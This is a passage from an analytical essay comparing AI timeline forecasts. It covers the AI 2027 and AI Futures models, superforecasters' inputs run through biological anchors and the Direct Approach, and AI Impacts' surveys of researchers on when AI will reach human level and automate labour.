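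Weights on anchors can't represent every hypothesis, because some don't correspond to any compute requirement. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, thought a new paradigm would make the whole calculation irrelevant, much as no amount of money could buy an aeroplane in 1900 but a modest sum could in 1920. He expected TAI before the 2050s because people would look for such a paradigm if the current one was slow. Astral Codex Ten notes that the new paradigm hasn't appeared, though his expectation of earlier dates has held up well.

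### Two models behind *AI 2027*

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), which accompanied the *AI 2027* scenario, included rival hypotheses both as inputs and as separate models. It estimated when a leading company would have a superhuman coder, an AI that does coding tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer. The company could use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many copies of this AI as it has research engineers.

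Their first model, time-horizon extension, extrapolates METR's measurements of task length. In March 2025 the leading AI could complete tasks that take people 15 minutes, with 80% reliability, and the forecasters thought this length was doubling about every 4.5 months. Lifland's median guess was that a superhuman coder would need to handle tasks of 10 working years, about 16 doublings away. He didn't know whether the doublings would speed up, so he assigned a probability to each possibility. The last column is a simple calculation from his medians.

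| Each doubling takes | Probability | Time to reach 10-year tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the one before | 45% | 3 years |
| The same time | 45% | 6 years |
| 10% more time | 10% | 14 years |

The full model also lets AI speed up AI research, which is part of the reason why its median, August 2027, was so early.

The second model, benchmarks-and-gaps, starts from the date when AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of automatically scored AI research tasks. It then adds the time needed to close each remaining gap, such as working in very large codebases or without automatic feedback. Three forecasters from FutureSearch also took part. The table gives the median years for a superhuman coder.

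| | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon extension | 2027 | 2027 | None |
| Benchmarks-and-gaps | 2028 | 2027 | 2032 |
| All things considered | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |

Switching models moved Lifland's median by about a year and Jurkovic's hardly at all, but different people's inputs to the same model gave medians five years apart. FutureSearch's median estimate for closing the feedback gap was 18 months at the 2024 rate of progress, while Lifland's was six months and Jurkovic's three. Adding up the medians for all the gaps gives roughly 75 months for FutureSearch, 43 for Lifland and 33 for Jurkovic. Using a single model therefore doesn't remove the need to combine people's judgements, and the published forecast didn't merge the three sets of estimates.

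The last row also contains considerations that neither model includes. According to *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, FutureSearch added about a year because governments might intervene and companies might stumble or not make superhuman coders their top priority.

The two models' similar dates were weak confirmation, because the models shared the same doubling time and the same calculation of how much AI speeds up research. In May 2025 Lifland corrected how both models handled diminishing returns to research, which alone delayed the first model's median by 13 months and the second's by eight. The forecasters later found a coding bug. If AI multiplied the pace of algorithmic progress by 1.1 at the start and by 8.5 at the end, the multiplier halfway should have been 1.87, but the code used 3.06. They estimated that the bug had moved the median by about nine months.

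### A five-year revision

In December 2025 the group replaced both models with the AI Futures Model, which covers arrival and takeoff in one set of equations. METR's trend still sets the compute requirement, but progress towards it now depends on human staff, automated coding and the computing power available for experiments.

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) compares the new model with time-horizon extension, using Lifland's median inputs for both. The date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031, and the group traced the five years to four changes:

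| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it can fully automate coding | About 2 years |
| New estimates of the inputs, mostly for the task-length trend | About 1 year |
| Slower projected growth in computing power and staff | About 1 year |
| Research also needs computing power for experiments | About 1 year |

The delay is only 3.25 years compared with the steady-doubling version of the older model. Either way, the group attributed only about 0.6 years of the delay to AI's measured task lengths growing more slowly than expected. It concluded that better modelling had changed its views more than new evidence had.

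*Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* points out that several newspapers compared the old forecast's most likely year with the new forecast's median. The comparison is misleading because a forecast with a long tail of later years has a median later than its most likely year.

The new model gives a 9% chance that a superhuman coder will arrive before the old model's median date, down from 50% in the old model. Largely the same people made this change within eight months, mostly by rewriting equations. The old model's spread reflected uncertainty about its inputs and could not include the chance that its treatment of diminishing returns was wrong.

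Lifland's own median, which already allowed for unknown mistakes, moved only from 2030 to 2032. The 2032 date is for the Automated Coder, a slightly easier milestone than the earlier forecast used.

In April 2026 the medians moved about a year and a half earlier, Kokotajlo's from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. This time the main cause was new data, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). METR had published an improved version of its measurements, and new AI systems had continued the fast trend seen since 2024. Both forecasters had assumed that task lengths doubled every 5.5 months. Kokotajlo cut this to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5.

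Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered the task length needed for an Automated Coder from three years to one. At a constant four months per doubling, this moves the date about six months earlier. He had therefore adjusted both a trend that METR can measure and a threshold that nobody can. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) moved its date by just one year, from 2032 to 2031.

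### Three anchors for one requirement

By August 2026 the group no longer wanted to rely on task length alone. Nobody knew what length corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite length does. The forecast also depended heavily on how much easier each doubling of task length is than the last. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing this parameter could move the Automated Coder's forecast arrival from 2028 to 2049.

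The group therefore added two other ways to estimate the requirement. One uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the AI Futures Project extrapolates uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo's median guesses were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder:

doublings needed = log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) = 4.2

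At five months each, the doublings take 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in about May 2028. Raising the threshold to 32, the full model's median, adds less than four months. If current uplift were only 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, the date would be spring 2030. There is far more room for disagreement about the required task length. In April 2025, Lifland's 80% range for the task length required for a superhuman coder ran from one month to 1,200 years, a span of nearly 14 doublings, or more than five years at his doubling time.

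A reader of the group's blog objected that AI speeding up programmers doesn't show that it can work without them. One reply was that AI is taking over coding work gradually, so the speedup indicates how much work remains. This is plausible, but the last tasks to be automated may be much harder than the earlier ones. The full model has a setting for that possibility.

The other new anchor is revenue. The model fits an exponential curve relating the leading AI company's annualised revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many AI benchmarks. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, and the index has been rising by about 15 points a year. The authors expect a slowdown, so their median estimates of current revenue growth are only five- to sevenfold a year. They then guess how much revenue a company would have when it first builds an Automated Coder. Several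 readers trusted this anchor least, because competition can hold down prices even as AI improves, and sales efforts or generous financing can raise revenue without better AI.

The group runs the model separately for each anchor, then mixes the three arrival distributions using each author's weights. Kokotajlo's weight on uplift is 49.9%, according to a reader who quoted the AI Futures Project's forecast page. In the runs with that anchor, the Automated Coder arrives in October 2027, with an 80% range from November 2026 to May 2031. That is earlier than the simple calculation's May 2028, partly because in the full model AI speeds up its own development.

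So the single model ends with a linear pool, but only over the requirement. All three versions use the same research equations and the same projections of computing power and staff. Kokotajlo was struck that the three methods gave basically the same answer "independently", and became slightly more confident. The agreement is some evidence about the requirement, but an error in the shared equations, like the one that moved the earlier model's forecast by years, would shift all three dates. The anchors also overlap, because better coding tools raise revenue, uplift and task length together.

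### A check with a simpler structure

One way to test a model's structure is to build another one. The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and Thomas Kwa of METR built a version with eight in about 15 hours. It leaves out task length, and AI never automates quite all of AI research. The main equation gives the share of research tasks that AI can do:

share automated / share not automated = (effective compute / E)^v

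E is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks, and v sets how quickly automation increases as AI improves. Kwa put the share of tasks AI could do in January 2026 at 25–50%, and 1/v between 1.5 and 4.2. With middle values for both, going from 37.5% to 99% takes about a two-million-fold increase in effective compute. He estimated that software efficiency was growing fivefold a year and computing power 2.6-fold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold. If that rate stayed constant, AI would reach 99% after 5.7 years, in autumn 2031. The median date in his simulations is later, in 2032, probably because computing power grows more slowly after 2029 and software becomes harder to improve.

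Kwa concluded that the complex model's results are fairly robust to simplification. But some of his parameter values came from other timeline models, and his projection of computing power after 2030 approximates the one in the AI Futures Model. The simpler model is therefore a good test of the complex model's equations but a poor test of the inputs they share. It also forecasts a different event, the automation of 99% of AI research, which involves more than coding.

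### One structure or several

When hypotheses share inputs, a single model uses each input once, which prevents accidental double counting. It also preserves relationships, such as the one between arrival date and takeoff speed, that averaging each quantity separately would lose. In 17% of the December model's runs, improvements in AI's research judgement alone would make each doubling of research speed take less than 70% as long as the one before. Among runs in which a superhuman coder arrives in 2027, the share is 35%. So early arrival and fast takeoff tend to go together in the model. Kokotajlo wasn't sure that they do, since a late arrival would leave vast amounts of computing power ready for the first capable AI.

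Using the same model also makes disagreements easier to trace. When a reader asked why Lifland's date was later than Kokotajlo's, the AI Futures Project listed the most important parameters. Changing Kokotajlo's doubling time from 4 months to Lifland's 4.5 moves Kokotajlo's date from June to October 2028. Further measurements could settle that part of the disagreement.

Pooling separate models is better when the hypotheses differ on which quantities matter. Semi-informative priors gives no estimate of coding uplift to use in the AI Futures Model, and none of that model's settings would fit Yudkowsky's new paradigm. Putting such views into one model requires inventing parameters for them, and Kwa warns that complex models are more sensitive to their assumptions, easier to overfit and harder to understand. A model's builders also tend to include the mechanisms they already believe in.

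A forecaster can use both methods by putting disagreements about numbers inside one model and then pooling it with models that have different structures. Past revisions give a rough idea of how much the pooling could matter. Kokotajlo's uplift runs give about a 90% chance of an Automated Coder by May 2031. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the model's structure makes every date four years too early, about the size of the December 2025 revision. In that case, the chance by May 2031 is what the runs now give for May 2027, or about 32%. The combined probability is 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 32%, or 73%. The 30% is a guess, and the error could run the other way, but an error that made the dates too late would add at most a few points because the model is already at 90%.

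## Running two compute models on superforecasters' inputs

Forecasters can find out how much a disagreement about inputs matters by putting one group's inputs into another group's model. The Forecasting Research Institute did this by running biological anchors and the Direct Approach with inputs from superforecasters in its 2022 tournament. The median date for TAI moved about 40 years later in biological anchors and 29 years later in the Direct Approach. When the institute asked the same group about TAI directly, their answers were later still.

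### The tournament and its questions

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Of these, 80 were superforecasters, whose records are mostly on short-range geopolitical and economic questions, and 89 were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biosecurity, climate change or general existential risk. They forecast alone, then discussed their forecasts in teams and revised them. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 soon enough to pay people for accuracy, so on long-run questions the organisers rewarded participants for predicting what other skilled forecasters would answer. They also gave prizes for the best written arguments. Yet *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that in four months neither the experts nor the superforecasters materially changed the other group's views.

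Three of the questions came close to inputs of the compute models:

- how much developers would spend on computing power for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050;
- the lowest price, on the same dates, of a widely used processor's capacity for a billion operations per second;
- how much less compute it would take by 2024 and 2030 to match AlexNet, the image classifier of 2012.

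Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, took the superforecasters' median answer for each date and worked out the steady growth rate that connects them. Their median for spending was $35 million in 2024 and roughly $300 million in 2050, an increase of about 8.5-fold:

doubling time = 26 years / log₂(8.5) = 8.4 years

Only 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each question. The experts were fewer, and only five or six of them specialised in AI.

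| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Spending on the largest run doubles every | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10^18 in 2025 | 7 × 10^17 in 2024 |
| Price of computing power halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Better algorithms halve the compute requirement every | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

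Cotra's figure for FLOP per dollar comes from her 2022 update. Her 2020 report used 4 × 10^17, so the superforecasters were more optimistic than the original model on that one input.

### Biological anchors with the new inputs

Hadshar kept Cotra's distribution for the compute requirement and replaced only the inputs in the table above.

| Inputs | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
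| Cotra's, from 2020 | 8% | 46% | 78% | About 2050 |
| Superforecasters' medians | 3% | 20% | 60% | About 2090 |
| Superforecasters' most aggressive | 6% | 32% | 71% | About 2065 |
| Superforecasters' most conservative | 1% | 7% | 31% | After 2100 |

With the superforecasters' median inputs, the chance of TAI by 2070 is about 35%, lower than Cotra's own inputs give for 2050. The most aggressive row combines the 95th percentile for spending and algorithms with the 5th percentile for prices, and the most conservative row does the reverse. Hadshar treats the two rows as a 90% confidence interval. The interval is probably too wide, since several unrelated inputs would rarely all be at the edge of their ranges. Even the top of the interval never reaches Cotra's probabilities.

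The median moves so far partly because the curve gains only about 0.8 percentage points a year after 2050, so small changes in probability shift the median by years. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) puts the median from the same exercise at about 2080. The later date fits the probabilities better, since a straight line from 35% in 2070 to 60% in 2100 crosses 50% in 2088.

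Spending growth contributed most to the difference, followed by the price of computing power. By 2040, the largest run costs $64 billion under Cotra's inputs but about $130 million under the superforecasters', nearly 500 times less. The superforecasters' slower fall in prices reduces the compute in that run by another factor of four. Their faster algorithmic progress offsets a factor of 4 to 34, depending on which of Cotra's halving times is used for comparison.

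Many superforecasters estimated future spending by applying a modest multiplier to current costs. Their teams argued that training costs had stayed near $10 million for several years, that companies were cutting budgets, and that a shortage of data would keep language models small. Cotra instead considered what a company would pay by 2040 if it had the incentive of building a transformative model, and estimated about $100 billion for the final training run.

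Some of the disagreement about hardware came from how the question was worded. The organisers asked for a chip's retail price, while Cotra assumed that large companies pay a third to half of that. She also counted savings from designing chips for machine learning, which the question left out. A few forecasters used outdated data and predicted future prices higher than what buyers were already paying.

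The comparison of algorithmic progress is the least exact of the three, because the tournament asked only about image classifiers. When Hadshar lengthened the superforecasters' halving time to 2.7 years, to match Cotra's allowance for slower progress on general systems, the results barely changed.

### The Direct Approach with the new inputs

The Forecasting Research Institute then repeated the exercise with Epoch's model, and Hadshar included the experts as well.

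| Inputs | By 2050 | By 2070 | By 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch's original defaults | 70% | 76% | 80% | 2036 |
| Superforecasters | 38% | 53% | 66% | 2065 |
| Experts | 49% | 65% | 74% | 2052 |

The model draws its inputs at random, so each figure is an average of five runs. Three of about 50 runs gave a median after 2100. Hadshar consulted Epoch, concluded that these were very likely a glitch, and left them out.

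Spending growth again had the largest effect. Epoch's range was 34% to 91% a year, and the superforecasters' was 6.4% to 11%. Algorithmic progress had nearly as large an effect. Hadshar couldn't use the superforecasters' hardware forecasts, because the Direct Approach's hardware input is the extra gain from specialised chips on top of Epoch's own projection.

The superforecasters' answers about algorithmic progress moved TAI earlier in the biological anchors model and later in the Direct Approach. Their halving time of 1.6 years is about 0.19 orders of magnitude a year, which is faster than Cotra's rate but below Epoch's range. Hadshar gives Epoch's range as 0.21 to 0.65 in one place and 0.35 to 0.75 in another, and the superforecasters' range of 0.09 to 0.2 is below both.

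### What the superforecasters answered directly

The tournament also had questions about the arrival of powerful AI, and a survey afterwards had more.

| Event | Superforecasters' median answer |
|---|---|
| "Advanced AI" exists | 2060, with a 90% range of 2035 to 2120 |
| The philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | 1% by 2030, 21% by 2050, 75% by 2100 |
| AGI exists (survey) | 13% by 2070 |
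| TAI exists (survey) | 3.75% by 2070 |
| World output grows more than 15% in a year (survey) | 3% by 2100 |

Different definitions explain part of the gap between 50% by 2060 and 3.75% by 2070. Advanced AI meant one system that could pass a two-hour Turing test against judges trying to expose it, answer questions well across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play. For the survey, AGI meant cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labour, or an equally profound transformation. TAI meant a year in which world output was more than 15% above its previous peak. Someone could expect a system to pass all four tests and still doubt that the economy would ever grow that fast.

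Wording can't explain all of the inconsistency. In the survey, TAI by 2070 and growth above 15% by 2100 are the same event with different deadlines, yet the superforecasters' median probability was lower for the later deadline. The experts' median was too, at 16% for TAI by 2070 and 10% for growth above 15% by 2100. If every respondent had been consistent, the medians would have been too, so at least some people contradicted themselves. The superforecasters' answers about AGI also conflicted. About 26% gave it at least even odds by 2070, but 38% agreed that it would arrive within 50 years.

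The survey answers are also less careful than the tournament answers. Respondents worked alone and without rewards between November 2022 and February 2023. The survey did include more superforecasters, 78 against about 30 for each tournament question. The tournament consensus on 2060 may partly result from discussion, which reduced the standard deviation of the superforecasters' dates for advanced AI by 38%, while the standard deviation among the nine AI experts rose by 35%.

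### Separating the inputs from the model

An equal-weight linear pool of the Direct Approach's 76% for 2070 and the superforecasters' 3.75% gives about 40%. That average doesn't show whether the two sides disagree about spending, about whether enough compute would produce TAI, or about what TAI means. Running the model on the superforecasters' inputs splits the gap into steps, and the last column gives the factor by which the odds fall at each step.

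| Forecast for 2070 | Probability | Fall in the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Direct Approach, Epoch's inputs | 76% | |
| Direct Approach, superforecasters' inputs | 53% | 2.8-fold |
| Superforecasters' own forecast of AGI | 13% | 7.5-fold |
| Superforecasters' own forecast of TAI | 3.75% | 3.8-fold |

The inputs account for the smallest step. The largest is between the model's output on the superforecasters' own inputs and their forecasts of AGI, so most of them would probably reject the model even with inputs they had chosen. Hadshar reached the same view from the superforecasters' comments during the tournament. The last step reflects the higher bar of 15% growth. For the experts, the inputs cut the odds by a factor of 1.7 and everything else cuts them by a factor of about 10.

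The split also lets a forecaster correct a wrong input without changing the other judgments. If the superforecasters adopted Epoch's inputs but stayed just as sceptical of the model and of explosive growth, their 3.75% would rise to about 10%. A linear pool doesn't allow this correction, because the input error can't be separated from the rest of the 3.75%.

The calculation assumes that the superforecasters' views on TAI depend on their views on compute in the way the model specifies. The superforecasters may never have connected the two.

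### How the compute forecasts have fared

The spending forecast was out of date before the tournament closed. Hadshar notes that Epoch estimated GPT-4 cost about $50 million to train in August 2022, more than the superforecasters expected for the largest run of 2024. Their forecasts of computing power per dollar were also too low. By 2023 Epoch's estimate had reached 4.2 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar, which was six times the superforecasters' median for the end of 2024, above the top of their range, and slightly above Cotra's figure for 2025.

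Growth since then has widened the gap. The superforecasters' medians imply that the computing power used in the largest run grows about 1.3-fold a year, but the observed rate is at least 3.6-fold. Epoch estimated that the largest run of 2023 cost $61 million. If costs grew 146% a year, the bottom of Epoch's revised range, the largest run would have passed the superforecasters' 2050 median of $300 million in 2025.

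The superforecasters' forecasts are even further off on the size of training runs. At their medians, $300 million buys about 1.7 × 10^28 FLOP in 2050. Epoch AI, in *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, judged that training runs of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, roughly twelve times as large, were likely possible by 2030. It's possible that nobody will pay for runs that large, but the superforecasters' figure is low because they expected little spending, and spending has been growing fast.

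Daniel Kokotajlo (kokotajlod on the Effective Altruism Forum) was baffled by these forecasts. He read Hadshar's conversion to mean that even the most aggressive forecasters expected a largest run of only $140 million in 2032. He later pointed out, in a correction in *All of kokotajlod's Comments + Replies*, that the doubling times were Hadshar's interpolation. The forecasters' 95th percentile for 2030 was $250 million, and their median was $100 million. Using the steady growth rate in the converted inputs gives only $57 million for 2030, so the conversion made the near-term forecast look worse than it was. He still thought $250 million was too low.

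Another commenter defended the forecasters, noting that they had answered before ChatGPT, before Microsoft's large investment in OpenAI and before much was public about GPT-4. Kokotajlo replied that Microsoft had already put a billion dollars into OpenAI in 2019, about half of it as computing power. Discussion in the tournament didn't improve the forecasts either. The experts' forecasts for the scale of AI experiments in 2030 began well above the superforecasters' and then fell towards them.

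The superforecasters made similar mistakes about what AI would be able to do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* checked the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the AI experts 8.6%. Across that question and three AI benchmarks, the superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

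These results don't show that the superforecasters are wrong about 2070. Over all 38 questions they were about as accurate as the experts, and short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with long-run views on existential risk. But simply extending the current trend beat the individual forecasters, and even their combined median didn't clearly outperform it. Epoch's default inputs are the same kind of extrapolation. The measured trend therefore looks like a better source than a panel for a model's inputs over the next few years. The institute's later panels may do better, since their members have watched several years of fast progress. The case for using the trend is weaker for 2050, because spending can't outgrow the world economy for long.

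### The input that stayed fixed

Kokotajlo's main objection was that the superforecasters gave no estimate of the compute requirement, which he considers by far the most important input and the most subjective. Hadshar used Cotra's estimate instead. If Kokotajlo puts in a requirement he finds reasonable and keeps everything else in Cotra's model, the median falls to around 2030. A distribution more extreme than Cotra's can push the date back as far as one likes. He called the exercise nice practice before tackling the requirement.

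Hadshar agreed that the requirement matters more, but replied that the other inputs still matter to anyone who accepts Cotra's distribution, because they move the median from about 2050 to about 2090. They hardly matter if the requirement is low. If TAI takes only 10^27 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, for example, the superforecasters' medians imply that the largest training run passes the requirement in 2027, since the largest run of 2024 is equivalent to about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP with 2020 algorithms and effective compute doubles each year. With Cotra's inputs, this happens by 2025, only two years earlier, compared with a difference of 40 years under Cotra's distribution.

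A commenter who replied to Kokotajlo raised a harder problem. Using the superforecasters' nearly flat spending in Kokotajlo's version of the model would still delay his dates noticeably. But if the superforecasters had shared his view of how much compute TAI requires, they would probably have forecast much more spending, because companies spend more when they think they are close to building it. Cotra's spending forecast already assumes that incentive, while the superforecasters thought TAI was very unlikely for decades. Hadshar's hybrid therefore combines Cotra's view of how much compute TAI requires with a forecast of spending by companies that don't expect to build it soon.

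The 2.8-fold step in the table therefore reflects both differences in inputs and the superforecasters' doubt about the model, which affected their spending forecasts. A future tournament could separate the two by also asking forecasters to estimate both the compute requirement and how much developers would spend if it were, say, 10^28 FLOP and if it were 10^35.

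## Comparing the models with surveys of AI researchers

AI researchers know the field better than the superforecasters do but have less practice at forecasting. AI Impacts surveyed researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. They gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2061 in the first survey and by 2042 in the latest. The 2042 date is earlier than the published median of biological anchors, but 13 years later than the date from the Direct Approach with its current inputs.

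### Who answered and what they were asked

In 2016 and 2022, AI Impacts surveyed people who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two large machine learning conferences. Its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reused almost all of the 2016 questions. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports 352 respondents in 2016 and 738 in 2022. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) analysed 2,778 responses to the third survey, which ran in autumn 2023 and added four more leading AI venues.

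Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes the fourth survey. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses and received 2,052 replies, a 10% response rate. It removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. It published the results in September 2026, 21 months after collecting them.

The surveys ask about human-level AI in two ways. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour arrives when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both questions come with an instruction to consider what is feasible, not what companies have adopted.

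Each respondent gives three points on an arrival distribution. Half receive three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and name a year for each, while the other half receive three future dates and name a probability for each. AI Impacts fits a gamma curve to each respondent's points and averages the curves, so the published forecast is an equal-weight linear pool of hundreds of individual forecasts.

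Survey forecasts depend heavily on whether respondents name years or probabilities. In 2023, respondents who named years put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those who named probabilities put it 34 years away. Adamczewski's reanalysis of the raw answers shows the same gap. The typical person naming years put the 50% point 20 years away, while the typical person naming probabilities gave a 30% chance by then and reached 50% only at 40 years. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they weight the two equally, and the headline date of 2047 depends on that choice.

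### The dates beside the models' medians

The table shows the year in which each survey's combined curve reaches 50%, beside the medians that the compute models had published by then.

| Survey | HLMI | Full automation of labour | Compute models' medians |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | None yet |
| Summer 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | Biological anchors 2052 |
| Autumn 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | Biological anchors 2052, Davidson 2043, Direct Approach 2036 |
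| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | Biological anchors 2052, Davidson 2043, Direct Approach 2029 |

The HLMI date from the 2022 survey was originally 2059 and moved to 2060 after small changes to the code and data cleaning. The 2036 date for the Direct Approach is from before Epoch revised its inputs.

In 2022, the only compute model in the table gave a date eight years earlier than the researchers' date. By late 2023 the researchers' date was earlier than that model's, and a year later it was also one year earlier than Davidson's published median. The order reversed partly because nobody had rerun the old models. Crox's rerun of Davidson's model gives about 2030, twelve years before the researchers' most recent date.

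In every survey, researchers' forecasts on the question about occupations are at least 46 years later than every model's. So the size of the gap, and for some models its direction, depends on which survey question the models are compared with.

### Tasks and occupations

AI Impacts intended "task" to be very general, so that any occupation would count as a complicated task. As the post *high level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* points out, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) should then come no earlier than full automation of labour. But the surveyed researchers put HLMI 75 years earlier in the 2016 survey, 104 years earlier in 2022, 69 years earlier in 2023 and 56 years earlier in 2024.

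The conflicting answers came from different people. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 1,714 participants received the HLMI question and 774 received the one about labour. Because the questions were assigned at random, differences of opinion between the groups are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

Grace and colleagues suggest several causes but can't choose between them. Only the HLMI question includes an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. The labour question, unlike the HLMI question, follows questions about particular jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher). Respondents also had to name an occupation likely to be among the last that machines could take over. Thinking about real jobs may have reminded people of obstacles that were less obvious when the question was about "every task". They may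 also have considered physical work, or whether employers would actually replace staff, despite being told to ignore adoption.

The forecasts about labour have also become shorter. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the median answers from 2016: 50 years for a 10% chance, 100 years for 50% and 200 years for 90%. Adamczewski's figures for the people who named years in 2023 are 40, 70 and 100 years. Researchers therefore gave shorter timelines for both questions, but a gap between the two remained.

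### How the analysis changes the headline date

Adamczewski treated the two questions as estimates of the same event and merged them. He took the median of the respondents' probabilities in each year instead of the mean. He also used his flexible curves instead of gamma curves, which makes little difference.

| Version of the 2023 results | 20% by | 50% by | 80% by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks, gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
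| Occupations, gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions, flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

His rerun of the original method for occupations gives 2110, against 2116 in the published paper.

Merging the questions probably accounts for most of the move from 2047 to 2073. An equal-weight average of the first two rows also reaches 50% in the 2070s, if the curves rise fairly smoothly between the points in the table.

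Using the median instead of the mean mainly changes the ends of the distribution. The median's 80% date, 2103, is earlier than that of either original curve. Many respondents think full automation is centuries away, which lowers the mean even at dates by which most others are nearly certain it will have happened. In the early years, a minority confident that automation will come soon raises the mean. Among those asked for the chance of full automation within 50 years, the mean answer was 25% and the median was 10%.

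Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement. He chose it because taking the median of the years gives the same curve as taking the median of the probabilities. Averaging years doesn't work because a few respondents gave enormous numbers, which put the mean answer for a 10% chance of full automation at about half a million years. Averaging log-odds also fails, since in nearly every year some of the fitted curves are indistinguishable from 0% or 100%. Capping everyone's probabilities fixes this, and a cap at 10% and 90% roughly reproduced the plain mean. He thought that cap extreme, because the survey itself asks people about 10% and 90%.

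He is moderately confident about merging the two questions, and found that reports of the survey had mentioned the HLMI date far more often than the later one. A single date that combines both prevents such selection, but it is open to the same objection as pooling models of different events. If the question about occupations made people think of adoption, 2073 blends the year when machines could do the work with the year when they will be doing it.

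He advises reporting two points instead of one median: respondents thought full automation had a 20% chance of being feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. He also wants readers to see how much the respondents disagree. The middle half gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for 2048.

### Why researchers and models differ

Part of the difference is in what they are dating. Davidson's model covers cognitive tasks, whereas HLMI also covers physical ones and requires machines to be cheaper than people. In 2023 respondents expected it to take 17 years before AI could install the electrical wiring in a new home, a problem that no compute requirement represents. But physical work isn't what they thought would take longest. Of the 39 tasks in the survey, they expected these six to take more than ten years:

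| Task | Years until even odds, from 2023 |
|---|---|
| Solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics | 27 |
| Prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals | 22 |
| Research and write a high-quality machine learning paper | 19 |
| Wire a new home | 17 |
| Replicate a high-quality machine learning paper | 12 |
| Work out the equations governing a virtual world | 12 |

Five of the six are intellectual work. When asked which occupations were likely to be automated last, respondents most often named ones in computing and mathematics, with 91 answers. Kokotajlo and Lifland's group expects AI to automate coding and AI research first, and then to speed up everything else. A common definition wouldn't remove this disagreement, which is about how AI will develop. On coding, the evidence so far favours the modellers, since AI could write simple Python code years before the researchers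 surveyed in 2022 had expected.

The researchers' lack of forecasting practice is a weaker explanation. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that the respondents are experts in AI research, not in AI forecasting, which helps explain why their answers depend so much on wording. But it doesn't explain why their dates are later than the models', because superforecasters, who have much more practice, also gave later dates than the models.

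Surveyed researchers have a mixed record on near-term milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* calls the 2016 panel's accuracy "mind-boggling" because the panel predicted that AI would write high school history essays by about 2023. The only outcome outside the panel's 90% ranges was for the video game *Angry Birds*, where the panel had been 90% sure that AI would beat people by then. The essay does not extend its praise to the 2022 survey.

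Respondents also seem to have forecast single tasks and high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) separately. Between 2022 and 2023, the expected dates for 32 repeated tasks moved one year earlier on average, and 11 of the 32 moved later, while the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier. A shift that large would be hard to explain if respondents had based their HLMI forecasts on their task forecasts. They may have been reacting to ChatGPT and GPT-4, which came out between the surveys, without rethinking each task.

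That reaction suggests that surveys lag behind events. The HLMI date moved only one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, when AI was already improving quickly. It then moved 13 years earlier, and another five in the following 14 months. If it had kept moving at that last rate, it would have been about 2034 or 2035 by the time AI Impacts published the fourth survey, which would close more than half of the gap to the Direct Approach. But the trend may not have continued. The Metaculus date, for example, moved later during 2025.

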